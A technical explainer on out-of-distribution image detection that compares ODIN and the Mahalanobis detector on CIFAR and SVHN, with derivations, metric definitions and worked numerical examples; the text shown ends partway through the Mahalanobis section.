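# ODIN, Mahalanobis-distance and Gram-matrix detectors for out-of-distribution images, compared on CIFAR and SVHN

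## The detection task, the image sets and the measures

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike the data a model was trained on. For an image classifier, in-distribution images come from the same source as the training images, while OOD images come from another source, which in most experiments is a different image dataset. A classifier trained on animals and vehicles will assign one of its own labels to a photograph of a house number, often with high confidence, and an OOD detector should flag that photograph before anyone relies on the label.

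The three detectors work on an already trained classifier without changing its weights. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, which uses the classifier's output scores. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) used the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread and correlation of the data, to measure how far an image's hidden activations lie from those of the training classes. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2019) used the correlations among hidden activations. All three papers use much the same small-image datasets and the same simple baseline for comparison.

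### Confidence, scores and thresholds

A classifier for N classes computes one raw score per class, the logit $f_i(x)$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i(x)=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{f_j(x)}}$$

These probabilities always sum to 1, with no share reserved for "none of these", so the classifier divides the whole amount among the classes it was trained on, whatever the image shows. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If one logit of ten is 5 and the others are 0, the top class gets 94%; if one is 25 and the others are 20, it also gets 94%. The formula therefore discards the overall level of the logits, which might have indicated that the image was unusual.

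The exponential also exaggerates small differences. Lowering that single logit from 5 to 3 reduces the top probability from 94% to 69%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attributed much of the overconfidence they saw to the exponential's fast growth. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average top probability was 91%.

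Top probabilities for unfamiliar images are too high to treat as confidence, but they still tend to be lower than those for familiar images. Hendrycks and Gimpel showed photographs of scenes to a classifier trained on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, and the top probability averaged 72%. A random CIFAR-10 test image had a higher top probability than a random scene about 95% of the time. With the hundred-class dataset CIFAR-100, the average for scenes was 56%, and the familiar image had the higher top probability 91% of the time.

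That is enough to build a detector on. Liang and colleagues put the task formally: test images arrive from a mixture of two distributions, P (the source of the training images) and Q (some other source), and the detector has to decide for each image whether it came from P. It does so with a score $s(x)$, one number per image, and a threshold $\delta$:

$$\text{flag } x \text{ as OOD if } s(x)\le\delta,\quad\text{accept it otherwise.}$$

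The softmax baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel uses the highest class probability as the score, $s(x)=\max_i p_i(x)$. *Igeood* (2022) notes that unscaled softmax probabilities are usually "spiky", with nearly all the probability on one class, which makes detection harder. ODIN also uses the highest probability, but alters the image and rescales the logits before computing it. The Mahalanobis and Gram-matrix detectors compute their scores from hidden activations instead. Unlike the other scores, the Gram-matrix score increases as an image becomes less like the training images, so that detector flags high values.

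A detector of this kind does not change the classifier's accuracy. Liang and colleagues point out that once an image has passed the test, the network can classify the original as usual.

### The image sets

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labelled subsets of the 80 Million Tiny Images collection. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes CIFAR-10 as 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels, with 6,000 images per class, 1,000 of them in the test set. UCF's *CIFAR-10 & CIFAR-100* lists the classes as airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same format but 100 narrower classes of 600 images each, grouped into 20 superclasses.

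SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of digits cropped from Google Street View photographs. TensorFlow's catalogue lists 531,131 "extra" images besides the usual training and test sets. Lee and colleagues left these out when they trained on SVHN.

The other three sets serve only as sources of OOD images. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes TinyImageNet as a subset of the object-recognition dataset ImageNet, and LSUN as a collection of scenes such as bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms. iSUN is a subset of SUN, another scene dataset.

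| Dataset | Content | Training images | Test images | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 classes of animals and vehicles | 50,000 | 10,000 | training set and OOD set |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 narrower classes | 50,000 | 10,000 | training set and OOD set |
| SVHN | digits 0–9 from house numbers | 73,257 | 26,032 | training set and OOD set |
| TinyImageNet | 200 ImageNet classes | – | 10,000 | OOD set |
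| LSUN | 10 kinds of scene | – | 10,000 | OOD set |
| iSUN | scenes | – | 8,925 | OOD set |

TinyImageNet and LSUN images must be reduced to 32×32 pixels before a CIFAR classifier can take them. Liang and colleagues made "resized" sets by shrinking whole images and "cropped" sets by cutting out random patches. The two kinds of set differ in difficulty. Lee and colleagues used only resized images.

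Each pair consists of a training dataset and an OOD dataset, written in that order. "CIFAR-10 vs SVHN" means that a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 is tested with SVHN's house-number images as the OOD data. Reversing the pair requires a different classifier and usually gives a different result. Some detectors also need their settings tuned before the test on a few OOD images, called tuning outliers.

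Near-OOD images resemble the training images in content and style, as in CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, where both sets contain small photographs of everyday things. Far-OOD images plainly differ, as in CIFAR-10 vs SVHN. Liang and colleagues measured the resemblance with the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance that compares similarities within each set of images with similarities across the two. ODIN generally did worse as that distance shrank. In an extreme case, they trained on 80 CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as the OOD set, which made detection very hard.

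The softmax baseline detects near-OOD and far-OOD images at similar rates in two experiments. With a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 test images, Sastry and Oore report that it flags 40.3% of CIFAR-100 images and 40.2% of SVHN images on the same network. In the split-CIFAR-100 experiment, it flagged 15.9% of images from the withheld classes and 15.6% of resized TinyImageNet images. A detector that does well on far-OOD pairs may therefore be no better than the baseline on near-OOD pairs, so results for the two need to be reported separately.

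### Networks, layers and gradients

Three convolutional networks recur in the experiments:

- DenseNet-100 has 100 layers, and within each of its blocks every layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers.
- ResNet-34 has 34 layers and adds the input of each small group of layers back to that group's output.
- Wide ResNet follows the same plan with more channels per layer; the main version in the ODIN paper has 28 layers and ten times the standard width.

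Liang and colleagues used DenseNet and Wide ResNet. Lee and colleagues used DenseNet and ResNet-34 and released the trained networks, which Sastry and Oore reused. The DenseNets in the first two papers have identical test errors, 4.81% on CIFAR-10 and 22.37% on CIFAR-100, which suggests that they are the same trained networks. The DenseNet results are therefore the easiest to compare across all three papers.

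A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input. Each filter produces one channel, and the grid of activations in that channel is its feature map. An early feature map might respond to edges of one orientation, and a late one to shapes more like a wheel or an ear. Sastry and Oore use "layer" broadly, for any set of values output directly by a convolution or an activation function. The penultimate layer is the last hidden layer before the logits.

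Training adjusts a network's weights by following a gradient, the list of derivatives that gives the effect of a small change in each weight. One can also hold the weights fixed and take derivatives with respect to the pixels. For a 32×32 colour image, this input gradient has 3,072 entries, one per pixel and colour, each giving the effect of a slight change there on a chosen quantity, such as the top softmax probability. Backpropagation, the procedure used in training, computes it in one backward pass. ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector both use the input gradient to shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the detector's own score, and then score the altered image. This step is called input perturbation, and the Gram-matrix detector does not use it.

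### The measures

In this literature, in-distribution images are the "positives", so a false positive is an OOD image that the detector accepted, and a true negative is an OOD image that it flagged.

TNR95, the true negative rate at 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD images flagged when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, and the area under it equals the probability that a random in-distribution image scores as more familiar than a random OOD image. Random guessing gives 50%. Detection accuracy is the highest average, over all thresholds, of the share of in-distribution images accepted and the share of OOD images flagged.

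A small invented example shows how the three relate. Suppose a detector gives these scores to twenty images:

| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
| In-distribution | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.92, 0.90, 0.62, 0.55 |
| OOD | 0.91, 0.80, 0.76, 0.71, 0.68, 0.65, 0.60, 0.52, 0.47, 0.41 |

No threshold accepts exactly 95% of ten images, so this example accepts nine. The threshold is then just below the second-lowest in-distribution score, say at 0.61. Six of the ten OOD images score above it and are wrongly accepted. The detector flags the other four, so its true negative rate is 40%.

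The AUROC is the share of the 100 pairs of one in-distribution and one OOD image in which the in-distribution image scores higher. The seven highest in-distribution scores exceed all ten OOD scores, which gives 70 such pairs. The remaining three (0.90, 0.62 and 0.55) exceed 9, 4 and 3 OOD scores respectively, so the AUROC is 86%. Detection accuracy is 85%, with a threshold of 0.85 that accepts eight in-distribution images and flags nine OOD images.

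Raising just the in-distribution score of 0.62 to 0.88 lets the threshold move up to 0.87. The detector then flags nine OOD images instead of four, so the true negative rate rises from 40% to 90%, while the AUROC rises from 86% to 91%. With thousands of images, one score no longer matters, but TNR95 still depends heavily on the lowest-scoring 5% of in-distribution images, the blurred or odd ones, because they fix the threshold, whereas AUROC averages over all the images.

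A detector can therefore have a high AUROC but a modest TNR95. If in-distribution and OOD scores followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 90% would correspond to a TNR95 of about 57%, 95% to about 75%, and 99% to about 95%. With real scores, TNR95 can be lower. For the softmax baseline on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, Lee and colleagues report the same AUROC of 89.9% on both of their networks, but a TNR95 of 40.2% on DenseNet and 32.5% on ResNet.

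TNR95 is also less reliable when copied between papers. Sastry and Oore used the ResNet that Lee and colleagues had released, and they report a baseline TNR95 of 50.5% on that same pair, with the same AUROC and detection accuracy (85.1%). An 18-point gap between nominally identical experiments looks more like a difference in computation or transcription than a difference in the detector.

Detection accuracy is measured at the best threshold, whereas the "detection error" that Liang and colleagues report fixes the threshold at 95% acceptance of in-distribution images. For the baseline on DenseNet, with CIFAR-10 vs resized TinyImageNet, their detection error is 22.9%, or 77.1% correct. Lee and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 88.5% for the same baseline and pair. Both papers report an AUROC of 94.1%, so the gap of about 11 points comes from the different definitions.

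Several papers also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which, unlike TNR95 and AUROC, depends on the proportion of in-distribution and out-of-distribution images in the test. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn about this, and it matters for SVHN because its test set is more than twice the size of CIFAR-10's.

Liang et al. and many later authors report the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, which is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts as in-distribution. TNR95 is 100% minus that figure, so the baseline's false positive rate of 34.7% on CIFAR-10 vs cropped TinyImageNet becomes a TNR95 of 65.3%. Every false positive rate from here on is converted to TNR95, and higher is better.

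## How ODIN scores an image

ODIN (short for "Out-of-DIstribution detector for Neural networks") makes two changes to the softmax baseline. It divides the logits by a constant, the temperature T, before computing probabilities, which changes how the logits combine into a score. It also perturbs the input by an amount of size ε, which adds information about how quickly the score responds to changes in the pixels.

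### The algorithm

With temperature T, the probability of class i among N classes is

$$p_i(x;T)=\frac{e^{f_i(x)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{f_j(x)/T}}$$

and the score $S(x;T)$ is the highest of these probabilities. T = 1 gives the ordinary softmax, which the network used in training. A higher T shrinks the differences between logits, so the probabilities become more even. The procedure of Liang and colleagues for one image is as follows:

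1. Run the image x through the network and compute $\log S(x;T)$ for the top class.
2. Backpropagate to obtain the gradient of $\log S$ with respect to the pixels.
3. Compute the altered image $\tilde{x}=x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(-\nabla_x\log S(x;T))$.
4. Run $\tilde{x}$ through the network and take $S(\tilde{x};T)$ as the score.
5. Flag x as OOD if the score is at or below the threshold δ.

The two minus signs in step 3 cancel, so each pixel value moves by ε in the direction that raises the score. This reverses a known attack on classifiers, which changes the pixels to lower the probability of the true class until the network makes a mistake. ODIN needs no true label because it raises the score of the class the network already predicts. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.0014 changes each one by only about a third of a brightness level in an 8-bit image.

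The baseline needs one forward pass per image, whereas ODIN needs a forward pass, a backward pass and a second forward pass. Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* that inference therefore takes at least three times as long as normal, since a backward pass usually takes longer than a forward one. They expect energy use to rise by at least the same factor. With ε = 0, ODIN needs only the first forward pass, like the baseline. That pass also gives the class label, so classifying an accepted image requires no extra computation.

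Once T and ε are fixed, δ can be set using only in-distribution images, at the value that accepts 95% of them. The right δ depends on T. At T = 1000, every score is just above 1/N, so δ is slightly above 0.1 for a ten-class detector. Choosing T and ε is harder, and Liang and colleagues used 1,000 images from each OOD set to do so. A later variant, *Generalized ODIN* (2020), chooses ε without OOD images.

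The classifier is more likely to misclassify the in-distribution images that ODIN wrongly flags than those it accepts. When Liang and colleagues set the threshold to accept 80% of CIFAR-10 test images, DenseNet correctly classified up to 98.5% of the accepted images but only around 82% of the rejected ones. The score therefore reflects how hard an image is to classify as well as how unfamiliar it is.

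### What temperature does to the score

A detector depends on which images score higher than others. Dividing all the logits by the same number can change that order, although it cannot change which class comes first for a given image.

To see how, write $\hat{y}$ for the top class and $\Delta_i=f_{\hat{y}}-f_i$ for the gap between its logit and the logit of class i. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{f_{\hat{y}}/T}$ gives

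$$S(x;T)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{i\neq\hat{y}}e^{-\Delta_i/T}}$$

At T = 1, a class whose logit is 3 below the top logit adds 0.050 to the denominator, while one 8 below adds only 0.0003. The ordinary softmax score therefore depends almost entirely on the classes whose logits are closest to the top.

When T is large compared with the gaps, each exponential is close to the first terms of its Taylor series, $e^{-u}\approx 1-u+u^2/2$. Substituting these terms gives

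$$S(x;T)\approx\frac{1}{N-\frac{N-1}{T}\left(U_1-\frac{U_2}{2T}\right)}$$

where

$$U_1=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i\neq\hat{y}}\Delta_i,\qquad U_2=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i\neq\hat{y}}\Delta_i^2.$$

U1 is the mean gap between the largest logit and each of the others, and U2 is the mean of the squares of those gaps. A larger U1 raises the score, while a larger U2 lowers it. U2 equals U1² plus the variance of the gaps, so if two images have the same U1, the one whose remaining logits are more spread out has the larger U2 and the lower score. As T increases, U2/2T shrinks towards zero and the ranking of images comes to depend on U1 alone.

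Two invented sets of four logits illustrate the change. Image A has logits (8, 5, 0, −1), with one logit close to the highest and two far below it. Image B has logits (5.5, 1, 1, 1), with a lower maximum and three equal logits below it.

| Temperature | Score of A | Score of B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.952 | 0.968 | B |
| 2 | 0.798 | 0.760 | A |
| 10 | 0.385 | 0.343 | A |
| 100 | 0.2626 | 0.2585 | A |
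| 1000 | 0.25125 | 0.25084 | A |

At T = 1 the close rival lowers A's score, and the large gaps to the two distant classes do little to raise it. At higher temperatures all three gaps affect the score. Their mean is 6.67 for A and 4.5 for B, so A scores higher. The order switches at about T = 1.4. By T = 1000 the scores differ only in the fourth decimal place, but a detector can still separate them with a threshold set between the two.

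### The limit at high temperature

Liang and colleagues prove that raising T eventually stops making a difference when there is no input perturbation. Their proof uses the limit

$$T\left(N-\frac{1}{S(x;T)}\right)\longrightarrow(N-1)\,U_1(x)\quad\text{as }T\to\infty.$$

In the example, the left side at T = 1000 is 19.92 for A and 13.47 for B, close to the limits of 20 and 13.5. The left side increases whenever S does, so a threshold on one is equivalent to a threshold on the other. As T grows, the shares of in-distribution and OOD images above the threshold therefore approach those of a detector that uses U1 as its score, and the detection error approaches a constant.

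The proposition explains why the effect of temperature levels off, but it does not guarantee that the constant is lower than the error at T = 1. Whether it is lower depends on how U1 and U2 differ between familiar and unfamiliar images, so Liang and colleagues measured both on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. U1 tended to be larger for CIFAR-10 test images than for OOD images, which helps detection at any temperature. Among images with the same U1, the CIFAR-10 images had a larger U2 on average, which hinders detection. A high temperature removes this disadvantage.

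They attribute this to some training classes sharing features while others have little in common. For a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog, the network gave "cat" a logit close to that of "dog", and gave "car" and "truck" much lower ones. For one cropped TinyImageNet image, it gave one class a large logit and the others similar, smaller ones. These are the patterns of A and B above. The high "cat" logit lowers the dog's ordinary softmax score, whereas U1 also takes account of how far the "truck" logit is below the "dog" logit.

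This reasoning applies less well when the OOD images resemble the training images. In the split-CIFAR-100 experiment, an apple from a training class and a red pepper from a withheld class produced very similar logits, with the second and third largest close to the largest for both images, so there was little difference for temperature scaling to amplify. The best temperature was 1 for all three networks, which means temperature scaling contributed nothing. Even with its best settings, ODIN on DenseNet flagged only 18.9% of the withheld images at 95% acceptance, three percentage points more than the baseline.

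If a very high temperature amounts to ranking by U1, one can skip the softmax and compute U1 directly. A different group, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), did this in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* and called the score LogitGap. They also give a theorem that LogitGap's false positive rate is no higher than that of the softmax score when the temperature exceeds 2(N − 1), which is 18 for ten classes and 198 for a hundred. ODIN's usual temperature of 1000 is above both. They add that the advantage grows with temperature, but this is hard to reconcile with the earlier limit. If the softmax ranking converges to the ranking by U1, any difference between the two must eventually disappear.

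The experiments by Liang, Hou and colleagues do suggest a weakness in U1 itself. It gives every class equal weight, including classes that have nothing to do with the image, and the logits of those classes overlap heavily between in-distribution and OOD images. Using CLIP (a model trained to match images with text) on 100 ImageNet classes, they got their best results by averaging over only the top 20–50% of the logits, whereas ODIN at high temperature always uses all of them. Using fewer or more made detection worse.

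### The difference from calibration

Temperature scaling is also a standard way to calibrate a classifier, which means making its confidence match its accuracy. Of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence, a calibrated classifier gets about 80 right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that modern networks are usually overconfident and that a single temperature corrects most of the problem. They choose the T that maximizes the likelihood of the correct labels on held-out images. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5% to 1.3%.

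Guo and colleagues use the same formula as ODIN, but for a different purpose. They assume that the training, validation and test images all come from the same distribution, so their method has no OOD images to separate. ODIN uses temperature to separate in-distribution images from OOD ones, and its outputs need not be meaningful as probabilities. Salehi and colleagues make this point, as does *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021).

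ODIN's usual temperature of 1000 is also several hundred times higher than the temperatures that calibrate a network best. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) reports that, for networks trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, the best temperatures were between 2.2 and 2.8 on CIFAR-10 and between 2.1 and 2.3 on CIFAR-100. At a temperature of 1000, a CIFAR-10 classifier that is right 95% of the time would give nearly every image a confidence of about 10%, which is useless as an estimate of accuracy.

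A calibrating temperature can still affect detection, because even a mild T changes how some images rank. In the example above, any T over about 1.4 put A ahead of B. Calibration sets T to match confidence to accuracy, while ODIN can keep raising T as long as this improves the separation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution images.

### What the perturbation adds

The second part of ODIN relies on another Taylor expansion, this time in the pixels. For a small change to the image,

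$$\log S(\tilde{x};T)\approx\log S(x;T)+(\tilde{x}-x)\cdot\nabla_x\log S(x;T).$$

ODIN moves each pixel by ε in the direction of its own derivative, so every term in the dot product is positive and the sum is

$$\log S(\tilde{x};T)\approx\log S(x;T)+\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x\log S(x;T)\rVert_1.$$

The 1-norm is the sum of the absolute values of all the derivatives. To first order, ε times this sum is the most the score can increase when no pixel value changes by more than ε. The increase is larger for images whose scores are more sensitive to their pixels.

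Temperature matters here too. Differentiating the formula for S gives

$$\nabla_x\log S(x;T)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i\neq\hat{y}}p_i(x;T)\,\nabla_x\Delta_i(x).$$

At T = 1, a confident prediction leaves almost no probability for the other classes, so all the weights $p_i$ in the sum are small and the gradient tends to be small as well. At a high temperature the weights are all close to 1/N, and the gradient becomes proportional to the gradient of U1. The step then raises U1 by about ε times the 1-norm of that gradient, so ODIN in effect ranks images by

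$$U_1(x)+\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x U_1(x)\rVert_1.$$

Suppose an in-distribution image and an OOD image both have a U1 of 5, with gradient norms of 1,000 and 400 respectively. A step of ε = 0.0014 raises U1 to 6.4 for the in-distribution image and 5.56 for the OOD image, so a threshold can now separate them. If the gradient norms were swapped, the OOD image would have the higher U1 after the step.

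The perturbation therefore helps only if in-distribution images tend to have larger gradients. Liang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images had larger gradient norms than most OOD images on their DenseNet at T = 1000. The same was true when they compared images with equal scores, both at T = 1000 and at T = 1. They observed this on particular networks and datasets, and it does not follow from the derivation. They list it among the phenomena that need a better understanding.

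Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) later found a difference in the opposite direction in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They changed the pixels to lower the score and kept the lowest value found over several steps. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist image corruptions, perturbations of the same size shifted the scores of OOD images more than those of in-distribution images. They report a similar difference on ordinary networks, and argue that raising the score, as ODIN does, produces false confidence on near-OOD images but has little effect on in-distribution images that the network already classifies confidently.

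This downward step has mixed results. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, adding it to the softmax baseline raised TNR95 from 46.9% to 61.8% with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, but lowered it from 76.4% to 71.3% with MNIST's handwritten digits. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, average TNR95 over near-OOD sets fell slightly, from 45.2% to 43.9%.

The two papers' results do not directly contradict each other, because they concern different quantities. Chen and colleagues measured shifts in the softmax probability itself, which hardly moves for an image whose top probability is already near 1. Liang and colleagues measured the gradient of its logarithm, mostly at a temperature where no probability is near 1, and their comparison at T = 1 was between images with equal scores. Still, the disagreement is a good reason not to treat large gradients as a general sign of a familiar image, since whether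 familiar or unfamiliar images respond more strongly depends on the score, the temperature and the network.

### Experiments with T and ε

Liang and colleagues varied T and ε on networks trained on CIFAR-10. With no perturbation, raising T improved detection, but the improvement levelled off above about T = 100, as expected from the limit. With T = 1, a suitable ε also improved detection. With T = 1000, a suitable ε improved detection further on most OOD sets, but too large an ε made the results worse. This is probably because the first-order approximation fails for larger steps, so the gain from the perturbation no longer follows the gradient norm.

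When T and ε were chosen for each pair, T = 1000 was best for every combination in the table below, but the best ε varied much more.

| OOD set | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 0.0014 | 0.0020 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 0.0014 | 0.0022 | 0.0011 | 0.0024 |
| LSUN, cropped | 0 | 0.0038 | 0 | 0.0038 |
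| LSUN, resized | 0.0014 | 0.0018 | 0.0006 | 0.0026 |
| iSUN | 0.0014 | 0.0020 | 0.0008 | 0.0026 |

Cropped LSUN is the odd case because its best ε was zero with CIFAR-10 as the training set but the largest in the table with CIFAR-100. A smaller Wide ResNet, with 40 layers and four times the standard width, gave the same two values, so the difference is unlikely to be specific to one network. The best ε therefore depends on the training set as well as the OOD images.

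(Liang and colleagues describe a search over 21 evenly spaced values from 0 to 0.004. Two of the Wide ResNet settings, 0.0005 and 0.0011, are not among those values, so the search must have included others.)

The perturbation size chosen on cropped LSUN was zero, so the settings from that set amount to temperature scaling alone. Liang and colleagues also tried these settings on the other sets, which makes it possible to separate the effects of temperature and perturbation. On DenseNet with CIFAR-10 vs resized TinyImageNet, the baseline's TNR95 was 59.3%. Temperature scaling alone raised it to 85.1%, and adding the perturbation raised it to 92.5%. On Wide ResNet, the figures were 54.4%, 67.1% and 74.5%. Temperature scaling accounted for more of the gain in both cases, which agrees with Salehi and colleagues' general assessment, though the perturbation still added about seven points.

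On cropped LSUN, temperature scaling alone raised DenseNet's TNR95 from 60.7% to 91.9%, but adding the perturbation with the settings that suited the other datasets reduced it to 86.2%. In the ranking formula above, this happens when the perturbation raises the scores of OOD images more than those of in-distribution images.

Later users of ODIN have simplified the search. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) tried only five temperatures, from 1 to 1000, and a handful of ε values. Testing fewer temperatures probably matters little, because the results change so little above 100, but skipping values of ε is riskier. For the larger ImageNet dataset, *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* kept T at 1000 and set ε to 0 because it found that the perturbation did not improve results further.

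## How the Mahalanobis detector scores an image

The Mahalanobis detector scores an image using the network's activations at several depths, and gives a low score to an image whose activations are far from those of every training class. Without its input perturbation, ODIN uses only the logits, of which a CIFAR-10 classifier has ten. Each logit is a weighted sum of the activations in the penultimate layer, which has 512 features in the ResNet that Lee and colleagues used, so much of the information in that layer doesn't affect ODIN's score.

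### The algorithm

The detector first needs some statistics from the training images, which it computes once:

1. Run every training image through the network and take the feature maps at the end of each dense block (in DenseNet) or residual block (in ResNet).
2. Average each feature map down to a single number, so that a layer $\ell$ with F channels gives a vector $f_\ell(x)$ of F numbers.
3. For each layer, compute the mean vector of each class and one covariance matrix for all the classes together.

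With $N_c$ training images in class c and N in total, the estimates for a layer are

$$\hat\mu_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}f(x_i),\qquad \hat\Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)^{\top}.$$

The covariance matrix measures how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together. It is called "tied" because all classes share one matrix, computed from each training image's deviation from its own class mean.

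To score a test image x, the detector does the following at each layer:

1. Find the class $\hat c$ whose mean is nearest, using the squared Mahalanobis distance $d_c^2(x)=(f(x)-\hat\mu_c)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\hat\mu_c)$.
2. Backpropagate to obtain the gradient of that distance with respect to the pixels, and compute the altered image $\hat x=x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x d_{\hat c}^2(x))$.
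3. Run $\hat x$ through the network and take $M_\ell=-\min_c d_c^2(\hat x)$ as the layer's score.

The final score is the weighted sum $\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell M_\ell$. Since every $M_\ell$ is a negative distance, higher means more familiar, as with ODIN.

Averaging the feature maps in the second fitting step makes the covariance matrix practical to compute and invert. A layer with 64 channels of 32×32 activations has 65,536 values, so without averaging the matrix would have about 4.3 billion entries. The matrix would also have no inverse, because 50,000 training images cannot vary in 65,536 independent directions. After averaging, the matrix is 64×64, but the detector loses all information about where in the image a feature occurred.

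Tying the covariance also makes it easier to estimate. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, too few to give each class its own invertible 512×512 covariance matrix, whereas a tied matrix uses all 50,000. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) makes this argument in general form. The tied matrix can still lack an inverse, for instance if some channels are always zero. According to *Igeood*, this happens often, and the usual remedy is a pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions in which the training features do not vary. Lee and colleagues nevertheless report that detection remains effective with small training sets.

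### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a layer has two features and the classifier has two classes, A with mean (0, 0) and B with mean (4, 0). The tied covariance matrix is diagonal, with a variance of 4 for the first feature and 0.25 for the second, so their standard deviations are 2 and 0.5.

| Point | Euclidean distance to A | Squared Mahalanobis distance to A | Squared Mahalanobis distance to B | Score |
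|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) | 2 | (−2)²/4 = 1 | (−6)²/4 = 9 | −1 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2²/0.25 = 16 | (−4)²/4 + 2²/0.25 = 20 | −16 |

Both points are closest to A and lie at the same ordinary distance from it. However, (−2, 0) is one standard deviation away in a direction where the training features vary a lot, while (0, 2) is four standard deviations away in a direction where they hardly vary. If class A followed a bell curve of this shape, 61% of its images would have a squared Mahalanobis distance above 1, and only 0.03% would have one above 16.

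With correlated features, the same calculation works along rotated axes. If $u_i$ are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix and $\lambda_i$ the variances along them, then

$$d_c^2(x)=\sum_i\frac{\big(u_i^{\top}(f(x)-\hat\mu_c)\big)^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) uses this form to show that the directions with the smallest variance get the largest weight. Dividing by $\lambda_i$ also fixes the scale of the distance. If the covariance matrix is invertible, the average squared distance from a training image to its own class mean equals the number of features. This is 2 in the example and 512 in the last layer of the ResNet, so a squared distance of 500 is ordinary in that layer.

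The weighting improves detection in practice. Using a ResNet, Lee and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance separated CIFAR-10 from TinyImageNet better than either the Euclidean distance or the softmax baseline did. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) reports AUROCs for CIFAR-10 vs SVHN of 93.9% with the Mahalanobis distance, 89.3% with the Euclidean distance and 89.9% with the softmax baseline.

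### From Gaussian classes to softmax

Why should this distance suit a network trained with softmax? Lee and colleagues start from Gaussian discriminant analysis, a classical method that models the features of each class as a multivariate bell curve and then uses Bayes' rule to classify. Write z for the feature vector $f(x)$, and suppose that class c has prior probability $\beta_c$ and features distributed as $\mathcal N(\mu_c,\Sigma)$, with the same Σ for every class. Bayes' rule gives

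$$P(y=c\mid z)=\frac{\beta_c\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)\big)}{\sum_k\beta_k\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12(z-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k)\big)}.$$

Expanding the exponent for class c produces three terms:

$$-\tfrac12 z^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z+\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z-\tfrac12\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c.$$

The first is the same for every class, so it cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. The rest is linear in z, which leaves

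$$P(y=c\mid z)=\frac{\exp(w_c^{\top}z+b_c)}{\sum_k\exp(w_k^{\top}z+b_k)},\qquad w_c=\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c,\quad b_c=-\tfrac12\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c+\log\beta_c.$$

The class posterior has the same form as a network's final layer followed by softmax. If each class had its own covariance matrix, the quadratic terms would not cancel and the scores inside the softmax would not be linear.

The term that cancels grows fastest as z moves away from the training data. In the example, with equal priors, the log-odds of A against B equal 2 minus the first feature, so the second feature does not affect them.

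| Point | Probability of class A | Squared Mahalanobis distance to A |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the mean of A | 88% | 0 |
| (−2, 0) | 98% | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 88% | 16 |
| (0, 20) | 88% | 1,600 |
| (−20, 0) | over 99.99% | 100 |

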